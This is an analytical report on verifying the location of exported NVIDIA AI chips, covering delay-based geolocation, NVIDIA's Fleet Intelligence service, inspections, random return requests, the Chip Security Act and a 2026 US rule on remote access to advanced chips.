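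The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to show that chips are outside China and Russia, since a handful can cover a continent far from both, such as South America. East Asia and eastern Europe need more, roughly one for each major city or region. Confirming that a chip is in a particular city or data centre would take many more. Even the highest estimate is small for an industry whose largest companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

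Renting servers from cloud companies, as in the H100 demonstration, would be cheaper and quicker than building a network. A rented server may respond more slowly than a dedicated one, but this only makes the circles larger. Trust is a bigger concern, because some of these companies also operate the chips to be checked. A verifier should not time a data centre's chips from a server that the data centre's operator controls.

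The firmware estimate is plausible because current chips already have a secret key and can sign with it. IAPS expects a firmware update could add the necessary functions, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that this could take as little as six months. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers he did not think it would be much work for NVIDIA. These estimates don't cover installing the update on chips already in use. The operator installs updates, so a chip in the wrong country would probably never get the update unless the chip needed it to work.

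### Ways to defeat the check

A private connection can be much faster than the ordinary internet, and IAPS points out that most research on delay-based location assumes the operator doesn't have one. How much this matters depends on the limit the verifier uses. The measured round trip between Shanghai and Osaka is about 48 milliseconds, while a straight fibre would need about 14. If the verifier accepted any reply under 40 milliseconds as Japanese because replies from Shanghai had been taking 48, an operator in Shanghai with a faster line could pass. A limit of 13.6 milliseconds would prevent this over fibre, and the strict bound of 9.1 milliseconds would prevent it over any connection.

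An intruder can also take control of a landmark and make it report whatever delay suits the operator, without interfering with the network. IAPS cites work in which false reports from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. One compromised landmark is enough to fool a verifier that accepts a chip based on a single fast reply. Requiring confirmation from several landmarks helps, but it means placing more of them near the borders where smuggling is likely, and IAPS warns that landmarks within an adversary's physical reach are easier to take over.

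*BFT-PoLoc* (2024) is a protocol meant to work even if a large share of the participants are dishonest. It adds signatures and hashes to delay measurements, then checks the measurements against geometric constraints on the distances, so a false report has to be consistent with many honest ones. Such a check is useful even without an attacker, because some landmarks will have the wrong position on file, as did the RIPE Atlas device that the Alpays discarded.

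If someone extracts the chip's key and copies it to a server elsewhere, the landmark correctly measures the distance to that server instead of to the chip. Neither a different speed limit nor better landmarks would prevent this.

Finally, a chip can answer only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, so it would not detect a diversion before the chips reached a data centre. An operator can also switch a chip off at any time. The verifier would at least know which unresponsive chips to ask about if it had a register of chips and their declared locations.

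Regular checks are more informative than single ones. A chip that answers from Singapore every hour cannot have worked in Hong Kong in between, because nobody could have shipped it there and back in time. If it answers once a year, it may have spent most of the year elsewhere. Since moving and reinstalling a server takes days, daily checks would probably be frequent enough.

IAPS thinks the method would raise the cost of smuggling and deter companies that fear exposure, but does not expect it to stop a determined state. This seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, although nobody has published a test of a complete system against an operator who was trying to cheat.

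### What a known location leaves open

A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key is within a certain distance of a landmark. If the key is still in its chip, the verifier can look up the chip's model and TPP in the vendor's records, as with any attestation. The delay contains no information about capability. An H20 and an H100 in the same rack would reply equally fast, and an H100 that could still sign replies but no longer calculate might reply just as fast.

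The delay also does not depend on who is using the chip. In AI Frontiers, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, presents this as a privacy benefit for customers, since the landmark receives no information about their data or work. But a company in Shanghai can rent an H100 in Singapore over the internet and train a model on it, and the chip would pass every location check.

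## Evidence from chips in use: vendor monitoring, diversion cases and inspections

NVIDIA already monitors some GPUs after selling them. Its Fleet Intelligence service collects data from customers' data centres and, on the newest GPUs, checks signed attestation reports every day. NVIDIA launched the service to help customers find faults and wasted power. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the service so that the US Commerce Department could audit them.

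### How Fleet Intelligence works

In December 2025 NVIDIA presented the service as optional software that customers would install themselves. The company said that the software could not change a GPU's configuration, and that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported on 13 May 2026 that the service was generally available. GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants can use it for free.

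The service works in four steps:

1. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server with GPUs, and enrols it with an access code from NVIDIA's website.
2. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and errors. It also collects information about the server's processor, network and software.
3. The agent sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer can view them.
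4. Once a day, or on demand, the agent obtains a signed report from each GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, the readings in step 2 pass from the GPU through the driver, NVML and another NVIDIA program on the host to the agent. The output of `nvidia-smi` takes largely the same route, so a software-level operator can alter the readings in the same places.

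Only step 4 uses the chip's signature, and that step does not work on every GPU. According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only on the last two. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide confirms that Hopper GPUs can use the service without attestation. Gu and colleagues obtained signed reports from an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, so the limit is in the service rather than the chips.

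NVIDIA also states in the installation guide that Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode, so customers can take part without changing how they run their workloads. However, a pass covers only the GPU's identity and firmware, not the host's driver.

If the 700 chips in the Malaysian data centre are H100s, Fleet Intelligence could give the official only unsigned data about them. An altered driver could still report 700 H100s after some had been removed. If the chips were Blackwell GPUs, the operator would need a genuine GPU to sign each report, but that GPU could be somewhere else.

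### Location labels and delay estimates

PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a December 2025 Reuters report that the software would estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Avellar and Grunewald add that the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a simpler arrangement, in which customers create "compute zones" for machines in the same data centre, state or country and assign each machine to one. The guide describes no delay-based check. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned. An operator can also enter the zone when enrolling the agent and overwrite it later, so a server in Shenzhen could be labelled "Singapore".

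The service may also store a measured location. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.9 list a "location" data field and a separate field for the compute zone's location. An auditor would need to know how the service fills each field.

If NVIDIA does measure delays, they put an upper limit on the distance to the GPU itself only when the GPU signs the timed reply. NVIDIA could time signed replies from Blackwell GPUs, but Fleet Intelligence gets no signed replies from Hopper GPUs.

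### What an operator can alter or withhold

| Information | Source | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware, Blackwell and later | Report signed by the GPU | Withhold it, or relay the request to another GPU |
| Identity, Hopper | Driver and NVML | Alter or withhold it |
| Clocks, power, temperature, utilization | Driver, NVML and other host software | Alter or withhold them |
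| Software versions, network, containers | Host | Alter or withhold them |
| Compute zone | Typed or selected by the customer | Enter any place |
| Location estimated from delay | Timing of network messages | Slow the reply, or answer from another machine |

An operator needs very little skill to withhold data. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide gives administrators commands to stop the agent, switch off parts of its monitoring or remove its enrolment. Once its enrolment is removed, the agent sends nothing to NVIDIA until someone enrols it again. NVIDIA recommends removing enrolment when retiring a machine or fixing a fault, so honest customers will also have gaps in their records. An auditor would have to ask about every gap and decide which explanations to believe.

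The agent's source code is public, so outsiders can check what the official version collects. But an operator can easily run an altered version, which could change any reading except the contents of a signed GPU report.

The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change that period, so an official investigating an old shipment might find no records. Customers can also download their inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit, so the official should get the records and the results of the attestation checks directly from NVIDIA.

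Fleet Intelligence collects clock speeds and utilization, which would help estimate how much computing a data centre has done, but these data come from the host. The official still has to look up the product to find a chip's maximum performance.

Neither NVIDIA's documentation nor the coverage of its November announcement mentions an independent test of the service against an operator trying to deceive it. NVIDIA quotes a satisfied early customer, the cloud company Lambda, but Lambda used the service to find faults in its own GPUs. The announcement gave no error rate for the location estimate.

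### The requirement of 30 November 2026

NVIDIA made the service compulsory in stages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that, earlier in November, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to its chips. Even then, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

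On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The records will be used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

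TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how the audits would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. NVIDIA can presumably refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that doesn't comply, but this is a strong incentive only if the neocloud plans to expand.

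The requirement also does not cover buyers that are not cloud companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the research nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified purchases through research initiatives and shell companies as routes into China. It traced $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and GPUs based on the AD102 design through regional trade. All of these chips are older than Blackwell, so Fleet Intelligence could not have attested them even if their owners had enrolled.

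### The Super Micro indictment

Inspectors who visit a data centre can also be deceived by replica servers, if US prosecutors' allegations in the 2026 Super Micro case are true. The prosecutors charged three men, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the conspirators allegedly set out the replicas for inspectors looking for servers that were already in China. Prosecutors also accuse one defendant of posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the same visit.

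Besides testing the equipment, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list submitted in advance and to examine labels for signs of tampering. In a footnote, they suggest screening chips by serial number first, then requesting a signed attestation from a powered-on chip.

A replica would need a live connection to a genuine GPU to pass that test. The alleged scheme left genuine servers running, or able to run, in China. Someone could put a small computer inside each replica and have it forward the inspector's nonce to the missing server. The reply would carry a valid signature from the GPU the inspector was looking for. To prevent this, inspectors would have to cut the machine's outside connections during the test, time the signed reply, or move the GPU to their own host.

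### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed International, a data-centre company based in Singapore. C4ADS linked it to hardware purchases worth $4.6 billion, and US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year whether it diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The purchases show how much hardware one customer can control, though their size is not in itself evidence of diversion. In April 2026 a landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that capacity could power about 52,000 H100s, half the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide.

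NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the company's no-sale list in June 2025. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, Huang later testified that this followed a visit by NVIDIA employees to a Megaspeed data centre, where some staff did not want them to examine the systems. The refusal was enough for NVIDIA to stop selling, but it does not prove diversion, because a company may have other reasons to keep a supplier away from its equipment.

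Huang's public statements were more reassuring. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In November 2026 he said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of NVIDIA GPUs and "counted every one".

Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people had smuggled computers containing NVIDIA chips into China, but denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him as saying that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. The Justice Department is also investigating.

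A complete and honest count would show how many chips were present that day, and NVIDIA could compare that number with its sales. But unless the count also identified each chip, it could not show whether some had been swapped for others. It also could not show where the chips went after the count.

Huang blamed the smuggling on companies further down the supply chain, his "customers' customers' customer". He told the committee that it was difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly where NVIDIA's chips end up. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together.

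He also presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as one of NVIDIA's measures against smuggling, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. His own description of the problem implies that the service has limited reach. It can monitor a neocloud that NVIDIA knows about and can pressure, but a buyer three sales away may be unknown to NVIDIA and has no reason to install the agent.

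Relying on NVIDIA to run the checks is also a problem. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that House members questioned Teter in private the day before the Senate hearing, and that some left doubting how rigorously the company had complied with US law. Two days before that questioning, NVIDIA had announced a new position, chief compliance officer. Regulators could reduce their dependence on the company by keeping their own register of chips and sending their own inspectors.

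### Inspections in person and by video

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking where chips are. The table gives their ratings for physical checks, with the delay-based method for comparison.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
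| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are broad grades, not measured detection rates. "Novel" means nobody currently uses the method to verify export controls, so a "high" rating for a novel method is a prediction.

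For an on-site inspection, the data centre first submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and its delivery records. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list. If the operator has replaced 70 of its 700 chips with replicas, a sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one replica. If the operator has replaced only 7, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. In both cases, the inspectors also have to recognise the replica.

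The list is a weak point because BIS's records of licence applications and exports show the total shipped to a customer over time, not what is in the building today. BIS requires inventory logs from data centres with a special pre-approved status, but its general record-keeping rules do not require them. Even without a good list, inspectors who visit a building can find that it is much too small to hold the chips its owner has bought.

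Inspections also take a lot of staff time. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to solve this. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, but no such system exists yet. They would reserve inspections for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something odd.

Fixed cameras can record activity at a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each camera an identity key and placing it in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks independently of the video.

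The main worry is that an operator could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. An auditor can make this harder by directing a walkthrough, in which an employee carries the camera and follows unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The auditor cannot handle the equipment over video, so a convincing replica is more likely to pass than it would be in a careful in-person inspection.

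### Random return requests

Under this proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register of chips and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

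They argue that return requests would place little burden on owners because data centres already replace broken GPUs, and they expect the requests to add only a small fraction to this work. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre, found that about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. BIS could lend owners a spare chip while theirs is away.

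For a small data centre, however, so few requests would detect very little. At 0.45 per cent, an operator with 700 GPUs replaces about three a year. Suppose a tenth of its chips are in China:

| Requests per year | Chance of selecting at least one missing chip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 12 | 72% |

Three requests would double the usual number of removals, and 12 would cause about four times as many removals as faults do. Requests would add proportionally much less work for a large fleet. An operator with 100,000 GPUs replaces about 450 a year, so 45 requests would add only a tenth to that work. If a tenth of the fleet were missing, those requests would have a 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip.

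The deadline may also be too long. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so an operator with 48 hours might fetch a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established delivery company, which would make it harder to ship from an unauthorised place, but an operator could still carry the chip to Singapore and hand it to the courier there. Requesting 20 chips at once would make this much more difficult.

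Owners could also send a replica, or put the requested serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff would therefore need training and secure storage, which Avellar and Grunewald call a meaningful administrative investment.

### Which check catches which deception

Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering the methods, with delay-based checks running continuously and anomalies leading to a video inspection or a visit. This makes sense because digital and physical checks tend to fail in different circumstances.

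| Situation | Digital checks | On-site inspection | Video | Return request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An altered driver lists absent chips | Attestation catches it, where available | Catches it | Probably catches it | Catches it if a missing chip is selected |
| A copied key answers for a chip abroad | Miss it | Catches it | Probably catches it | Catches it if that chip is selected |
| Replicas stand in for real servers | Attestation catches those that cannot relay | Catches it if inspectors test the machines | May miss it | Catches it if a missing chip is selected |
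| Chips leave between visits | Daily signed and timed replies catch it | Misses it | Fixed cameras may catch it | May catch it |
| The building holds unregistered chips | Miss it | May catch it | May catch it | Misses it |
| A restricted company uses the chips remotely | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Remote use is a practical concern. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To detect this, a regulator would have to check customer records and audit how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer.

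Chips in an undeclared building also escape every check in the table, unless a register shows that they are missing from where they should be. The IAEA faced the same problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country.

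Return requests take the chip away from the operator's host, an advantage that Avellar and Grunewald do not develop. Embassy staff could install the GPU in their own server, send it a nonce and run a timed calculation. The operator could not interfere by altering the driver or relaying the challenge over a network. This would work for an H100 that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest, and it would expose a swapped serial number if NVIDIA's records linked the number on the label to the key in the chip. The staff would need a compatible server for each type of GPU, so it might be cheaper to equip one laboratory in each region than every embassy.

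## The rules proposed and adopted, and the dispute over them

Two US measures from 2026 are the most relevant to verifying AI chips abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passing in early December, would make the Commerce Department require evidence that exported chips have not gone to forbidden countries. A Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, restricts who may use such chips over the internet. Neither requires anyone to test a chip's compute capability once an operator has it.

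### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists three other Republicans and four Democrats as the first sponsors, and Senator Tom Cotton as the sponsor of a companion bill.

The original U.S. House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Export licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Attempts to spoof the location check counted as tampering.

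Commerce then had a year to study further mechanisms. The study had to cover ways to prevent tampering, to verify what work a chip is doing, and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. The last of these could include a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In late June Huizenga drafted another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A package of amendments added a companion version to the Senate's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

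In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had approved including the act in the final defence package. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on the day Jensen Huang testified. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, so the act was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the June text.

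| Subject | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Some mechanism to detect diversion within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders within 180 days | Commerce may require them when a check fails |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional for Commerce |
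| Verifying a chip's work | Part of the study | Not mentioned |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | No instruction to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible, partly on grounds of US competitiveness |

If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to name its planned mechanisms by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. Commerce could delay stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and urges Americans to press Commerce to act well before them.

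### What the June 2026 text would accept

Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could choose among four kinds of evidence:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them or from another body Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
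- any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

The bill's "attestations" are statements made by companies, not chips, so they are only as reliable as the company and its records. An American cloud company in Singapore might comply without timing any replies. Commerce could impose stricter requirements on the Malaysian data centre, because the bill allows them to vary by region and company according to the risk of diversion.

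Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out, or borrow chips to replace missing ones. The wording lets Commerce order surprise visits but doesn't require it to.

The wording on location checks leaves a similar gap. "Secure software" could mean a program on the host that signs replies with its own key. An operator could then leave the server in Malaysia, send the GPUs to China, and still pass the check. To prevent this, Commerce's regulations would have to require the GPU itself to sign the replies.

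The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The 700 H100s already in the Malaysian data centre would therefore not be covered as long as their user and use stayed the same. Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. A compulsory record would help enforcement more than a shorter deadline, because officials cannot tell which chips have stopped responding without a list of them.

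The bill defines covered chips by their export classification, which depends on TPP, but it does not provide for laboratory tests like those BIS requires before H200s go to China.

### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Under the June text, the act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

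This clause is weaker than a ban. NVIDIA could still build in a kill switch voluntarily, and another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. But a company ordered to install a kill switch could argue that the order had no basis in this act.

The act also would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and the first requirement would have to use techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Commerce could ask for a firmware update that lets existing chips sign timed replies, but it could hardly start with FlexHEG-style sealed enclosures and guarantee processors, which do not yet exist as products.

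### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100s could rent them in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had for years advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau.

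The 700 H100s in the Malaysian example add up to about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. If the operator had another 300 in an undeclared room and rented those to Chinese companies too, the total would be about 15.8 million. With newer hardware, the undeclared room could be small. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), four racks of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, with 72 in each, exceed the threshold by themselves.

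The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, including those with only a digital link, so splitting the chips between sites that share their work doesn't lower the total. Two such sites with 400 H100s each would together offer about 12.7 million TPP.

A second test is based on the customer's share of a data centre's computing. BIS interprets a 2023 rule as already requiring a licence when a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total. The Malaysian data centre could therefore stay under 12 million TPP and still be a prohibited destination if one Chinese customer used 400 of its 700 chips. To apply this test, an official needs to know how much computing the customer uses and how much the whole data centre has.

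The rule also applies to operators after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts providing restricted access with chips it already owns, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres already providing such access when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

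### The evidence BIS expects

Exporters must document customer checks that cover direct and indirect ownership. If a data centre does not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator can delay its reply to a location check and blame the network, but under this rule an operator that fails to supply enough information may not receive its next shipment.

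The customer checks must also cover the customer's own clients. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply AI models for companies in restricted countries. It would cover a Singaporean firm that rents GPUs to train a model for a client in Shanghai.

All of this evidence concerns customers, and the operator prepares most of it. If a Shanghai company rents through a front company with false ownership papers, the data centre operator may have records that show no problem and believe they are accurate. A signed report from the GPU would not reveal the real customer, because it has no field for the customer.

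Besides the control on data centres, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. In the first five countries, recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Each report lists the buyer, destination, product, TPP and quantity, according to the National Law Review. These reports could start a register, but they record only deliveries and would not show whether a chip was moved a month after it arrived.

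The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to control remote access. That bill has not become law. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, also contains provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies. If Congress passes them, BIS may have a stronger legal basis for the rule.

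### The supporters' case

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly argue that smuggling happens on a large scale and that current enforcement misses too much of it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said China was trying to evade the controls. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports his committee's conclusion that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted NVIDIA chips to develop its AI model. The committee also pointed to the criminal charges in the Super Micro case and a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia.

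These cases are allegations that chips left an approved destination, which is the problem location checks address. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged" so that officials can tell which country they are in. That would need only modest precision. The Center for AI Safety's estimate of about 50 miles would be enough in Singapore or Malaysia, though not near a border with restricted territory.

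The sponsors also present the bill as a way to sell more chips. In the May 2025 text, they predict that better detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text keeps part of this idea by asking Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips that include the mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence for every new shipment might reasonably accept sending a signed location reply in exchange for faster approval. However, the bill does not guarantee faster approval, since Commerce only has to make recommendations.

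### The industry's case and NVIDIA's change of position

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, later said in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

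The association's word "untested" is fair, because no one has published tests against an operator trying to cheat. The H100 prototype makes "infeasible" harder to defend, and the bill offers audits as an alternative for chips that cannot take part.

NVIDIA has made a separate security argument. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and built-in backdoors would give hackers a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that let officials recover users' keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber accepted optional software for monitoring and locating equipment, as long as the user controlled it.

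NVIDIA could lose sales if customers suspect its chips contain a hidden control and look for another supplier. It still earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and nearby markets in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, although it has told investors not to expect revenue from China. The bill could reduce trust beyond these markets, because its requirement covers exports to every foreign country. In response to this concern, the bill includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions held. Commerce would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

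In November 2026, NVIDIA decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This weakens the company's earlier distinction between optional and imposed monitoring, because those neoclouds must now accept monitoring to get NVIDIA's chips. The decision is consistent with Reber's objection to kill switches, since Fleet Intelligence reads data from GPUs but does not shut them down.

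The decision also gives Commerce the easy option of accepting Fleet Intelligence under the bill's fourth category by deciding that it inspires "significant confidence." For H100s, that would mean accepting unsigned data from the operator's host.

### China's questions about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

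The bill may not have covered the H20. The chip's TPP of about 2,370 is under the 2,400 threshold, and dividing it by the die area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 2.9. These figures put the H20 outside the two 3A090 paragraphs for processors, so Commerce could have included it only by treating it as substantially similar to a listed chip.

Still, the regulator's concern is understandable. The American bill would require American companies to help US officials track chips abroad, and its first version directed the Commerce Department to study ways to alter illegally acquired chips. A Chinese buyer would have to trust that the location function did no more than its designers claimed.

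### What a signed reply reveals and what the vendor can do with it

A signed reply shows which chip answered, when, from which network address, and its maximum possible distance from the landmark, but nothing about the chip's work. NVIDIA or a US agency could use records from many checks to map a country's AI chips and see roughly when each one was online. A foreign government may reasonably treat such a map as sensitive.

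Fleet Intelligence, the tool that NVIDIA now requires, collects much more data than the signed reply described in the bill would contain, so a customer worried about privacy should prefer the signed reply.

The vendor cannot use the signature to command the chip. A stop command would need separate firmware to carry it out, and the host could block the command by passing on only the nonce. Location verification becomes a kill switch only if the firmware also stops the chip when it has not completed a recent check. The June text does not direct Commerce to require that.

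The first of two remaining risks is that new firmware could contain an exploitable flaw, although a function that accepts a 32-byte nonce and returns a signature offers few opportunities for attack. Filtering the messages on the host reduces this risk further.

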